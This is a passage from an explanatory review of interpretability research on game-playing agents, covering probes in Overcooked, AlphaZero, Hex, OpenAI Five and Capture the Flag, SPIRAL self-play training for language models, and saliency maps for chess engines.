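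Mon-Williams and colleagues tested whether the agents stored information about their partners. They recorded games with 46 partners and trained linear probes on the agents' hidden states to predict each partner's speed at one of the subtasks. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than one trained on random numbers. They improved as the agent saw more of its partner, and did best with the full version of the agent. They did worst with the agent that had no influence, even though that agent, unlike the single-partner agent, had trained with varied partners.

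The likely reason is that knowing a partner's speed is useful only if it changes what the agent should do. An agent that assigns the work should treat a partner who is much faster with ingredients differently from one who is much faster at serving, so training rewards it for telling them apart. If the agent cannot assign the work, the same routine may be nearly as good with both. The agent's own speed mattered for a similar reason. The researchers always made it wait 2 steps between actions because they had found that a faster agent learned to ignore its partner and a slower one struggled to learn at all.

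The no-influence comparison is not perfectly controlled, however. In that agent's test games, the partner switched subtasks halfway through because the agent could not tell it to switch, so the agent could not see how fast the partner was at the second subtask until late in the game. Some of the difference in probe results may therefore come from what the agents had seen rather than what they had learned to remember.

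In another experiment, a partner with different speeds took over at a random moment in half of the training games. In the test games, the first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and a partner with the opposite strengths took over after 300 of the 600 time steps. The rate of soup delivery recovered after the change in all three kitchens tested. The agent had its partner work mostly on ingredients before the change and mostly on serving afterwards, and its hidden states came to resemble those from games played entirely with the second kind of partner.

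The researchers also trained "blind" agents, which knew only their own position, the direction they were facing and what they were holding. Their partners worked only on ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. A blind agent could still pick up clues from its own actions, such as whether it came away from the pot with soup. With new partners, these agents delivered an average of 9.43 soups per game. The equivalent agent trained with a single partner delivered 5.8, and the one without memory delivered 1.08.

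The blind agents had no subtask to assign, so adapting to a partner can be worthwhile even without direct control over it. For example, an agent can do more of the work itself when its partner is unreliable. But the test partners acted at random either at most 10% of the time or at least 90% of the time, so the agents only had to distinguish very good partners from very bad ones, and their scores do not show how they did so.

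These results all come from one game, in kitchens no larger than five squares by five. For the two experiments with partners of different speeds, the researchers trained each agent five times per kitchen and kept the best result, so the findings describe successful training runs rather than typical ones. The extra action for directing the partner is unusual, because people and robots can rarely set what a colleague does at every moment. The probes show that the hidden state contained information about the partner, but nobody edited that state to see whether the agent would then assign the work differently.

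Zhang and colleagues found something similar in agents that could not direct their partners. A linear probe could predict from a CECP agent's internal state whether its partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and the predictions improved during the game. The same kind of probe failed on an agent trained only by self-play in varied kitchens. However, CECP also uses varied partners and trains the agent to predict the next state of the game, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

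Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the agents' behaviour depended on their partners' skill. They compared an agent's actions in situations it had often met with partners of all three skill levels. In all five standard kitchens, its choices varied with the partner's level more than chance would explain. In one example, the agent is holding an onion, the nearest pot contains one onion and another pot contains two. The agent usually uses the nearest pot when its partner is skilled, but with a weak partner it tends to turn to the other pot, where its onion is the last one needed to start cooking. This is better evidence than a probe alone that an agent uses information about its partner, although it does not identify which part of the internal state is responsible.

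### Do agents track what others intend to do?

A partner's speed stays the same for a whole game, or at least half of one, but its intentions can change from moment to moment. An agent has to infer those intentions from movements that may fit several plans.

*Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022) describes a test in which three agents had to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which landmark each of the other agents would end up at. Probes that used the activations of the network's first hidden layer were right 55% to 80% of the time, depending on how far the game had progressed. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and probes that used the agent's raw observations did little better.

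The second comparison matters because the observations already contained everyone's position. A linear probe cannot calculate from these positions which landmark is nearest to whom, so its success with the hidden layer suggests that the network had already computed some of this. Predictions from the second layer, which is closer to the choice of action, were less accurate. The agents may have needed to predict only whether their own landmark would be free, not exactly where the others were going.

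With the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, so a probe could score well by always giving the same answer. Before running this test, the researchers prevented this by shuffling the order in which the other agents appeared in each agent's input.

The agents' favourite landmarks also caused problems with new partners. The researchers paired a trained agent with two simple ones that always went to fixed landmarks, leaving one free. In the run they describe in detail, the original team covered all three landmarks in 48% of games. The new team did so more often when the free landmark was the trained agent's favourite, and much less often when it was its least favourite. The agent's apparent teamwork had depended partly on a convention about who took which landmark. Shuffling reduced this problem as well.

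The 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes an attempt to change what an agent "believes" about its partner. Two agents moved through a nine-by-seven grid in which three corridors led to three goals. Each was given its own goal but not the other's, and they lost reward if they collided in a corridor. A probe on one agent's internal state predicted which corridor the other would take. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance, to 0.903 by the fifth step.

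The author then added the probe's direction for a particular corridor to the agent's internal state during a game. If the agent relied on that information, it should have acted as though its partner were heading for that corridor. Its action probabilities changed slightly at that step, but its behaviour stayed much the same. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random change of the same kind. The author suggests that the direction that best predicts the partner's goal may not be the one the rest of the network uses.

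The probe's success also has simpler explanations. By the fifth step, the partner's position may have revealed its corridor, and the post includes no comparison with a probe on the raw observations. The author also points out that the two agents shared the same weights. What looks like one agent's inference about the other may therefore be a by-product of using one network for both.

The method failed in Overcooked. In the grid, the agent's internal state had the same layout as the board, so the author could match its parts to particular squares. The ready-made Overcooked agents compressed the kitchen into 64 numbers with no such layout. Adding a direction associated with dishes lowered the team's score by 20 points, but the author could not tell whether the agent now "saw" a dish, where that dish was or who was holding it.

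### SPIRAL: learning to reason by playing games

With language models, researchers can test whether playing against others teaches anything useful outside the game. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game and Kuhn poker (which uses only three cards). One model played both sides, writing out its reasoning before each move. It learned only from who won, without seeing any mathematics problems or examples of good play.

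As in GameSmith, the training program subtracts a baseline from each result. SPIRAL keeps a separate baseline $b$ for each seat in each game, updates it after every result $R$, and calculates how much that result should count, $A$:

$$b \leftarrow 0.95\,b + 0.05\,R, \qquad A = R - b$$

Without these baselines, the model gradually stopped reasoning and simply gave its moves. Its score on mathematics problems then fell from 35% to 12%.

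In the comparison most informative about the opponent's role, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn poker, either by self-play or against a different language model that stayed fixed. They then tested it on eight benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Opponent during training | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No game training | 34.0% |
| Mistral-Small-3, fixed | 29.6% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite, fixed | 33.4% |
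| A copy of itself | 43.4% |

Playing poker was not enough to improve the model's reasoning. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a model with a fixed opponent learning to exploit that opponent's habits. The model trained against Gemini won none of its games early in training and 62.5% near the end. In self-play, the model won 51% to 52% of its games against a version from 16 training steps earlier.

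These win rates suggest that the difference may also have arisen because the Gemini opponent was too strong at first and too predictable later. A model that loses every game receives the same reward whatever it does, so it has very little to learn from. A fixed opponent of more suitable strength, or a series of them, might have trained the model better.

Training on all three games gave the best results. The table compares this training with imitation, in which the model learned from 25,000 winning games played by the larger Qwen3-32B.

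| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play helped every model, but the last two, which had already been trained further after pretraining, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on Qwen3-4B-Base with three random seeds, and the averages barely changed, at 39.6% for imitation and 44.5% for self-play. They did not repeat the comparison with fixed opponents across multiple seeds.

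Self-play also prepared the model better than imitation did for harder versions of the games, such as tic-tac-toe on a five-by-five board. On these versions, its average win rate against Gemini-2.0-Flash was 36.1% after self-play and 18.4% after imitation. The gap was smaller on the original games, where the win rates were 47.1% and 39.1%.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics problems raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score to 46.0%, slightly more than self-play on the three games did. Adding self-play after the mathematics training raised the average by about two more points, so the model learned something from the games that it had not learned from the problems.

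### Which reasoning carries over

To find out what the model had learned, Liu and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1, to look for recurring patterns in the first model's written reasoning. GPT-4.1 examined 290 games of Kuhn poker and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems from different stages of training. Three patterns appeared in both the poker and the mathematics. The table gives their frequency late in training.

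| Pattern | Poker games | Mathematics solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Working through separate cases | 72% | 71% |
| Calculating expected values | 78% | 28% |
| Recognising regularities | 35% | 45% |

In poker, for example, the model may compare the outcomes of folding and calling. In mathematics, it may try $n = 0$, $n = 1$ and so on. Expected values are useful in fewer mathematics problems, which would explain why they appear less often there.

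All three patterns became more common in the games during training, while the mathematics scores rose. This is weak evidence that the model carried habits over from the games to mathematics. A pattern can be equally common in both without one causing the other, and mathematics solutions often work through cases anyway. The poker sample also focused on games the model had won. A stronger test would suppress one of the patterns during game training and check whether this lowered the mathematics score.

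*Stratagem* (Feng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) challenges SPIRAL on similar grounds. SPIRAL rewards all the reasoning before a win equally, whether the model calculated expected values or merely remembered that a king beats a queen, but only the calculation is likely to help with mathematics.

They also ran SPIRAL's published code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got smaller gains. Their average score over the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1% before training to 37.5% after it, a gain of 4.4 points rather than 10.5. The score fell from 50% to 45% on one mathematics competition, AMC-23, and stayed at 10% on another, AIME 2024. These tests are short, so a few questions can change the result considerably. Liu and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging 32 attempts at each question in these competitions.

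Stratagem keeps the games but has GPT-4 grade the reasoning as well:

$$A_{\text{new}} = A\,\varphi + 0.2\,\psi$$

Here φ, between 0 and 1, measures how abstract and well structured the reasoning is, and ψ, between −1 and 1, measures whether it develops from turn to turn. If a win counts as 0.6, φ is 0.5 and ψ is 1, the new value is 0.5. Oddly, a loss counts in full after abstract reasoning but for less after reasoning tied to the game, because φ shrinks penalties as well as rewards.

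The average over the eight benchmarks rose to 43.3%, well above the result Feng and colleagues got for SPIRAL but slightly below the 44.5% that Liu and colleagues had reported for it. In a separate test, five people rated how abstract the reasoning in games was, from 1 to 5, without knowing which model had produced it. The untrained model averaged 2.48, SPIRAL 3.24 and Stratagem 4.06. Rewards for winning had therefore made the reasoning more abstract even without a grader.

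Li and colleagues raise a different doubt with GameSmith, where most of the improvement came from imitating a stronger model rather than from self-play. Much of what self-play teaches an untrained model may therefore be reasoning habits that it could also learn by imitation. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, however, self-play beat imitation for all five models, but the form of imitation they used was much weaker. It improved Qwen3-4B-Base by less than 6 points, while Li and colleagues' version improved it by about 15 with the same three games, though the two groups used different sets of benchmarks.

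## Testing which game concepts a network represents

AlphaZero's network outputs only move probabilities and an evaluation, so researchers train probes on its activations to find out what such a network has learned about its game. The Overcooked studies probed for one property of a partner, such as its speed, while studies of larger systems have probed for hundreds of concepts at once.

### How to build a probe

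Suppose a researcher wants to know whether AlphaZero's chess network represents the bishop pair, meaning that a player still has both bishops. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, tested for this and about 200 other concepts in five steps:

1. Write a program that calculates the concept from a position. For the bishop pair, it returns 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Other concepts take a range of values, such as the difference in the number of pawns.
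2. Use the program to label a large set of positions. The researchers used up to 100,000 positions from recorded human games for each probe.
3. Run the positions through the network and record the activations of one layer. Each of AlphaZero's 20 layers has 16,384 of them.
4. Fit a simple model that predicts the label from the activations, without changing the network.
5. Test the model on positions that played no part in the fitting.

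The simple model is usually linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

$$g(z) = w^{\top} z + b$$

Here $z$ is the list of activations, $w$ the list of weights and $b$ a constant. For a yes-or-no concept, the function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns the sum into a probability. The fitting program chooses the weights to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(g(z_n) - c_n\right)^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1$$

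where $c_n$ is the label of position $n$. The first term penalises wrong predictions. The second adds up the sizes of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero, so the probe can use only a small share of the activations. Without this restriction, a probe with 16,384 weights could pick up accidental patterns in the training positions. A simple probe also leaves less room for the probe itself to work out the concept.

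For concepts with a range of values, the score on the test positions is

$$r^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_m \left(c_m - g(z_m)\right)^2}{\sum_m \left(c_m - \bar{c}\right)^2}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average label. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always answers with the average scores 0. Suppose three positions have material differences of −3, 0 and 3, and the probe predicts −2, 0 and 2. The squared errors add up to 2 and the squared distances from the average to 18, so $r^2$ is about 0.89. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers used equal numbers of both answers and rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0. A probe that is right 90% of the time then scores 0.8.

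The label can also be a list of numbers. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), linear probes on language models predict the probability that an opponent will choose each action.

### What to compare a probe with

A high score alone is weak evidence of what a network has learned, because all the chess concepts are functions of the position. The input already contains the information, and no network can add to it. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in an earlier version of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, compare this to an encrypted image, which can hold the same information as the original but is much harder to understand. A network's layers can put the information into a form that a simple model can read. Testing whether training has taught a network to do this requires several comparisons.

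The first control is a probe on the raw input. A linear probe can count each side's pieces from AlphaZero's input alone, so its success on later layers is not evidence that the network learned to count them. A linear probe has more difficulty detecting from the input whether the player to move is in check, because that depends on the relative positions of several pieces.

Another comparison uses an untrained network, whose weights are random. AlphaZero's first layer turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations, and this expansion can make some concepts easier for a probe to detect even when the weights are random. A further test trains the probe on random labels to see whether it can score well by memorising them. In the chess study, the score for random labels was zero at every layer and every stage of training.

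A language model already has a lot of knowledge before it is trained on a game. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) reports probes on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B before and after reinforcement learning on a game. Probes for how far a game had progressed had an AUC of 1.000, the highest possible, both before and after this training, so the training cannot explain the result. AUC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a random "yes" case than to a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. To check for memorising, the researchers shuffled the labels 999 times for each comparison, which gave an average AUC of 0.50 and a highest of 0.61.

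### Capture the Flag

In 2018, Jaderberg and colleagues probed the agents that had learned Capture the Flag in a population. They wrote 40 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do I have the flag?", and applied each to five moments from the recent past to the near future, which gave 200 features. For each feature, they trained a linear probe on the agent's hidden state, using 4.5 million game situations and the correct answers from the game engine.

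These agents see only what is in front of them and must remember or infer much of the rest. Their probes can therefore test whether a network represents parts of the game it cannot see, which the chess probes cannot do because a chess network sees the whole board. One probe predicted whether both flags were "stray", meaning that players had dropped them away from their bases. It had an AUC of 91% on the population-trained agent and 70% on an agent trained by self-play.

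The population may not explain this difference, because the two agents also differed in memory, rewards and training settings. The self-play agent had a single recurrent network. The population-trained agent had two, one of which updated less often, and a memory store that it could read from and write to. Its rewards and training settings had also evolved, while the self-play agent used the game's standard points as its reward.

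The researchers trained two intermediate agents, but reported the probe results only for the self-play agent and the full one. They did compare all four on a version of the game without opponents, in which two copies of an agent work together to collect flags:

| Training partners and opponents | Rewards | Memory | Flags per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of itself | Standard points | Simple | 9 |
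| Population | Standard points | Simple | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | Simple | 23 |
| Population | Evolved | Two speeds and extra store | 37 |

The largest increase came from the new memory design. The table measures performance rather than knowledge, but memory may plausibly explain the gap in the probe results too, since the full agent did particularly well on features about the past. The increase from 9 to 14 flags does not show the effect of varied partners alone, because the evolved settings were introduced at the same step.

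Jaderberg and colleagues also looked for single units that tracked a feature. For each feature, they found the unit and threshold that best separated "yes" from "no", and called the unit selective if this rule was right more than 97% of the time over 100 games. One unit was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding the flag. After 45,000 training games this information was spread over many units, but by about 200,000 games that single unit was enough to tell whether the teammate had the flag. The full agent had four highly selective units, and the self-play agent had two.

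The 97% threshold is easier to meet for rare events. If a teammate holds the flag 2% of the time, a rule that always answers "no" is right 98% of the time. The researchers also plotted the units' activity in different situations, which is better evidence that the units respond to the event. But nobody switched the teammate unit on or off to see whether the agent would then behave as though its teammate had the flag.

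### OpenAI Five: predicting events and planning them

A probe can also predict later events in a game. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained small networks, which they called hidden state decoders, to predict future events from OpenAI Five's hidden state. These events included the destruction of a tower (a building that defends a team's base) and a hero's arrival at a particular place on the map.

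The training system cut games into slices of 34 seconds, so it could not simply look up what happened a minute later. The researchers therefore gave each time step a label that grows as the event approaches:

$$y_t = \max(\gamma\, y_{t+1},\, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The label is 1 just before the event and is multiplied by γ for each step further back. OpenAI Five took 7.5 steps per second and γ was 1 − 1/900, so the label is about 0.78 at 30 seconds before the event and 0.47 at 90 seconds before.

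If a slice ends before the event, the training program uses the decoder's own prediction as the value of $y$ at the boundary. For example, if the decoder outputs 0.5 at the end of a slice with no event, the label 100 steps earlier is 0.5 × γ¹⁰⁰, or about 0.45. Value functions learn about distant rewards in the same way. For quantities that add up, such as gold, the researchers used $y_t = \gamma\, y_{t+1} + x_t$ instead.

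Raiman and colleagues tested the decoders on 1,000 self-play games. As the agent trained, its hidden state allowed correct predictions further in advance, and they describe the results as evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against the world champions, a decoder predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to destroy them. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then dropped the prediction when an enemy hero came to defend it.

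Berner and colleagues ask whether the agent plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. This is hard to answer because a strong team near a weakly defended tower will probably destroy it soon in either case. A decoder could therefore predict the attack from the heroes' positions and strength, even if the agent had not yet chosen a target.

The decoders also predicted events that the agent had no reason to plan. They predicted when the enemy would destroy one of the buildings of the agent's team, and when one of the team's heroes was in danger of dying. In one example, the prediction of death rose sharply but the hero narrowly escaped. Successful prediction therefore shows that the hidden state contains information about what is likely to happen in the game, but not that the agent intends it to happen.

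Raiman and colleagues argue that the hidden state is one of the few places where a long-term plan could be stored, since the agent has to act consistently over long stretches of play. But an agent that chose afresh at every step could also act consistently if the situation changed slowly. They report no comparison with decoders trained on the raw observations or on an untrained network. Such comparisons matter more here than for linear probes, because the decoders had several layers and could do some of the calculation themselves. Editing the hidden state until the decoder predicted an attack on a different tower, then checking whether the heroes went there, would test planning directly.

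### When and where chess concepts appear in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues added the missing comparisons and applied them at a much larger scale. They took 93 concepts from the chess program Stockfish 8, which evaluates positions by adding up human-designed scores for things like king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). They wrote programs for another 116. For each concept, they trained separate probes on every layer and on versions of the network saved throughout a million training steps. They studied the network without tree search.

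The resulting charts, called what-when-where plots, each show the probe's score for one concept by layer and training step. They include two of the comparisons automatically, because layer 0 is the raw input and training step 0 is the untrained network. If a score is low at both and high elsewhere, the network must have learned to make the concept easier to read.

For many concepts, probe scores in AlphaZero stayed low until about 32,000 training steps, then rose quickly. In the trained network, scores typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. From 64,000 steps onwards, a probe at layer 10 could predict Stockfish's overall evaluation with an $r^2$ above 0.75, although AlphaZero was trained without Stockfish's evaluations or human games.

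One concept was whether the opponent could give checkmate in one move if it were their turn. Its score rose through the whole network. This suggests that the network itself computes some consequences of the opponent's possible moves, rather than relying on the tree search for all of them.

In well-trained networks, linear probes became better at predicting Stockfish's scores for threats and material through the early layers, then much worse in the later ones. The network may use this information in a later calculation and then discard it, or convert it into a form that a linear probe cannot read. A researcher who probed only the last layer would have missed it.

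McGrath and colleagues repeated the probing on a second training run, which started from different random weights, and found very similar plots. The timing and location of these concepts were therefore not specific to the first run.

### What a low or high score can hide

A linear probe can miss information that is present. McGrath and colleagues give the example of a network that marks a capturable queen by activating a unit for the queen's square, which spreads the information over 64 units. A sparse probe may use only the units for the squares where queens are most often captured. It will then score below 1, although the network represents the concept perfectly. Several concepts about pawns had low scores, possibly for this reason, since there are usually more pawns than other pieces to keep track of.

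More flexible probes would reduce this problem but bring back another, since they can calculate the concept themselves. There is also no fixed score above which a concept counts as present. McGrath and colleagues trust a sharp rise in the score between layers or training steps more than any particular value.

The researchers looked at the positions where the probe predicting Stockfish's overall evaluation from AlphaZero's network was most wrong. The probe rated 12 of these as better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's search continues until a sequence of captures has finished, so its evaluation of a single position does not need to allow for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through an exchange, so it helps if its network's evaluation does allow for the next capture. The probe's errors may therefore reflect a real difference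 between the two programs.

A high probe score can be misleading because some concepts occur together in the data. One unit in AlphaZero's first layer responded to a pattern of pieces near the centre of the board. Its activation also correlated with rooks being in the corners, because the pattern appears almost only in openings, when the rooks have not yet moved. A probe could therefore use this unit to help predict where the rooks are, although the unit detects something else. Testing the probe on new positions does not reveal this problem if the pattern and the cornered rooks occur together there too.

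McGrath and colleagues used the same human games throughout, so changes in the scores came from the network rather than the positions. But AlphaZero's own games may contain different combinations of concepts, and a probe trained on human games could be less accurate on them.

Changing one concept while leaving the rest alone would help, but this is often impossible in chess. For instance, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. Researchers can instead change the network's activations directly, as they have since done with other chess networks. McGrath and colleagues did not attempt this, and warn that it could push the network into states that never occur in play.

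Finally, probing can detect only the concepts that researchers chose to test. Most scores levelled off halfway through the network, so the later layers may be choosing moves or computing things that were not tested. The researchers also used a method that breaks activations into recurring patterns without labels. Some of these patterns were easy to interpret, such as those showing the squares that the opponent's pieces could reach, but most of those in the later layers remained unexplained. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* searches for concepts that people do not have.

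### AlphaZero's evaluation in human terms

To see how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's judgement of a position, McGrath and colleagues reversed the procedure. They used the values of human concepts, $c_1$ to $c_J$, to predict the network's own evaluation $v$:

$$\hat{v} = \tanh\left(w_1 c_1 + \dots + w_J c_J + b\right)$$

The tanh function keeps the prediction between −1 and 1, the range of AlphaZero's evaluations. A larger weight means the concept contributes more to the prediction.

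The researchers first used only the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. In chess books, a knight or bishop is traditionally worth three pawns, a rook five and a queen nine. When they divided each piece's weight by the pawn's weight, the results approached these values after about 128,000 training steps.

They then used six of Stockfish's broader concepts. Material and space were the first to have weights clearly different from zero, at 2,000 training steps. King safety, threats and mobility followed after 8,000 steps, and became much more important from about 32,000, when probes could also read them more accurately. Imbalance, which scores combinations of pieces such as the bishop pair, had almost no weight, and probes could read it from the early layers but not from the last one. Both methods therefore indicate that it plays little direct part in the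 evaluation.

This relates the concepts to the network's output more directly than probing does, but it still shows only a correlation. Mobility would get a weight even if AlphaZero relied on something else that usually accompanies it.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and one of the study's authors, provided some independent support. Before seeing the other results, he examined games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps won all 100 of its games against the one from 16,000, and Kramnik put this down to a better grasp of material. He thought the main improvement between 32,000 and 64,000 steps was in judging king safety, so his order, with material before king safety, matches that of the weights.

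### AlphaZero's openings and human history

McGrath and colleagues also asked whether AlphaZero discovered chess openings in the same order as people had. White has 20 possible first moves. An untrained network gives each about the same probability, and AlphaZero gradually narrowed its choice as it trained. In recorded human games, the range of first moves widened over time.

The researchers measured this range by its entropy, $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability of each move. Twenty equally likely moves have an entropy of 4.32 bits, and the entropy is 0 if everybody plays the same move.

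| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 4.32 bits, before training | 2.86 bits, after a million steps |
| Human games | 0.33 bits, years 1400 to 1800 | 1.87 bits, end of the 20th century |

The early human figure is low because nearly all players moved the king's pawn two squares. However, it comes from only 135 surviving games, most of them presumably by good players. AlphaZero's record includes its time as a complete beginner, and its training games contained deliberate randomness. The opposite trends may therefore reflect differences between the two records as much as differences in how people and networks learn.

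AlphaZero's openings also differed between training runs. In the Ruy Lopez, a common opening, Black has two main replies on the third move, which many experts consider equally good. After a million training steps, two of four runs favoured the Berlin Defence, with probabilities of 93% and 89%. The other two favoured moving the a-pawn one square, with probabilities of 89% and 86%. Networks can thus develop concepts that appear very similar when probed and still settle on different moves. The difference matters little in chess, where neither player needs the other to make the same choice.

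### Hex: whether the agent uses what it represents

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, tested separately whether an agent represents a concept and whether the agent can use it. They studied Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and the first to connect their two sides with an unbroken chain wins. An earlier project had trained the agent with AlphaZero's method on a nine-by-nine board.

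The nine concepts tested come from guides for human players. The simplest is the bridge, in which two of a player's pieces are not adjacent but share two empty neighbouring cells. If the opponent takes one of these cells, the player can take the other and connect the pieces. Another concept is the dead cell, an empty cell that cannot affect the result, whoever fills it.

For the probes, the researchers generated 2,500 boards for each concept. Boards without the concept had the same kinds and numbers of pieces in different places, so a probe could not succeed by counting pieces. As a further control, the researchers rearranged the cells of every board in the same way. These shuffled boards contained the same information but no longer made sense as Hex positions. Selectivity, which is probe accuracy on the real boards minus probe accuracy on the shuffled ones, measures how much more readable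 the network makes patterns that matter in Hex.

The tests of use gave the agent 100 boards for each concept, which it could win only by playing the concept correctly. In a bridge test, the opponent takes one of the two cells, and the agent loses unless it takes the other. By the end of training, the agent could use all seven concepts that help a player connect pieces, and the probes could detect them, though selectivity was low for two concepts that were easy to recognise even on shuffled boards.

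The agent did less well with dead cells. In 25% of the tests, it still filled them. It may have recognised them anyway, because AlphaZero's training rewards winning but not winning quickly, so a wasted move doesn't reduce the reward when the game is already won. In one such position, the agent took more moves than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. An agent can therefore fail a test of use because it has no reason to use the concept, which is why the researchers designed the other tests so that the agent had to use it.

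Performance in the tests of use began to improve before the probes' accuracy did, although both levelled off near the end of training. This order is unexpected if an agent must represent a concept before using it. Lovering and colleagues attribute it to the tree search, which can find the winning reply in a bridge by trying moves, even if the network does not recognise the pattern. The network then learns to imitate the search, and the concept becomes readable in its activations. Consistent with this, the agent passed the tests earlier in training when it used search than when it relied only on the network's move probabilities.

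The comparison depends on how the start of improvement is defined. The researchers used the first point at which a score rose 5% above its starting value, but a 5% rise may not mean the same in a test of play as in a test of probe accuracy. A linear probe could also miss an early, non-linear form of the concept. The correct move had begun to stand out from the alternatives before the agent could reliably play it, which is a sign of such earlier learning. The researchers suspected that the network was first learning which cells are neighbours, because its design does not include this information. But the layout of the board appeared in its weights only at about the same time as the other concepts.

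Lovering and colleagues also compared where in the network the concepts were easiest to read. They made two versions of each board. In one, the pattern was already connected to the player's sides, so using it would win at once. In the other, it was useful but not yet decisive. Probes read the decisive patterns best in the last layers and the others best in the middle layers. This could be because the last layers are closest to the choice of move. Or recognising a decisive pattern may take more layers, because the network has to follow the chain of pieces all the way to both sides.

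The tests of whether an agent uses a concept also have a weakness, because the opponent was about to complete a winning chain in all the forced positions. An agent could pass the tests by learning to block such chains, without distinguishing a bridge from any other pattern. The agent did somewhat better on some concepts than on others, which suggests that the pattern made some difference. But Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the agent failed to use a concept on the same boards where the network failed to recognise it.

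## Tracing how a network chooses its move

Probes can find a concept in a network's activations, but they don't show how the network gets from a position to a move. To trace this, researchers alter something on the board or inside the network and measure how the move probabilities change.

### Changing the pieces on the board

A saliency map highlights the parts of an input that a decision depended on. The simplest way to make one for a board game is to remove each piece in turn and see how the program's evaluation changes. But removing a queen lowers the value of nearly every move, so the queen looks important even when it has nothing to do with the chosen move.

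Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, look for the pieces that matter to one move in particular. Their method, SARFA, first turns the values of all legal moves into shares that add up to 1. The share of the chosen move $\hat{a}$ in position $s$ is

$$P(s,\hat{a}) = \frac{e^{Q(s,\hat{a})}}{\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}}.$$

The drop in this share when a piece disappears is $\Delta p$. If removing the piece lowers every move's value equally, $\Delta p$ is 0. A second number, $K$, is 1 if the removal leaves the relative values of the other moves unchanged, and approaches 0 the more it alters them. The piece's score combines the two:

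$$S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

Suppose removing a knight lowers the chosen move's share by 0.4. If the other moves keep their relative values, the knight scores 0.57. If the removal also changes those relative values so that $K$ is 0.2, the knight scores 0.27.

Puri and colleagues gave 15 chess puzzles to 40 fairly strong players, with or without a saliency map.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
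|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| First older method | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Second older method | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

In the study, SARFA's maps helped people find a good move, while the older maps were worse than none. But a map can help by marking the key pieces even if the program reached its move in some other way. The program was also Stockfish 10, which relies on search and a hand-designed evaluation rather than on self-play training. Because SARFA removes one piece at a time, it cannot show that an empty square mattered, and it may give two defenders low scores if either would be enough.

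Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, criticise how researchers use such maps. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that rested on saliency maps. Only three of these claims came with further experimental evidence. In Breakout, a single-player game in which a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, maps highlighted gaps in the wall, which led to the popular claim that agents had learned to aim at them. When Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall, the highlighting did not move with the gap. They recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and then testing these by experiment.

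### Leela Chess Zero

Much of the work on what happens inside the network uses Leela Chess Zero (Leela), an open-source chess engine that, like AlphaZero, learns from self-play and tree search. Most of these studies examined the same version, which learned from games played by an earlier Leela network, not from its own.

This version is a transformer with 15 layers. It represents each of the 64 squares by a list of 768 numbers, which every layer updates in two steps. In the attention step, 24 components called heads move information between squares. Each head computes a weight for each of the 4,096 pairs of squares to determine how much information one square takes from another. In the feed-forward step, the network processes each square separately. After the last layer, the network scores a move using only the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Researchers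 therefore look for information about a move in the lists for the squares it involves.

Researchers usually switch off the tree search, so that any calculation they find takes place in the network itself. Even without search, Leela has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

### Evidence of look-ahead

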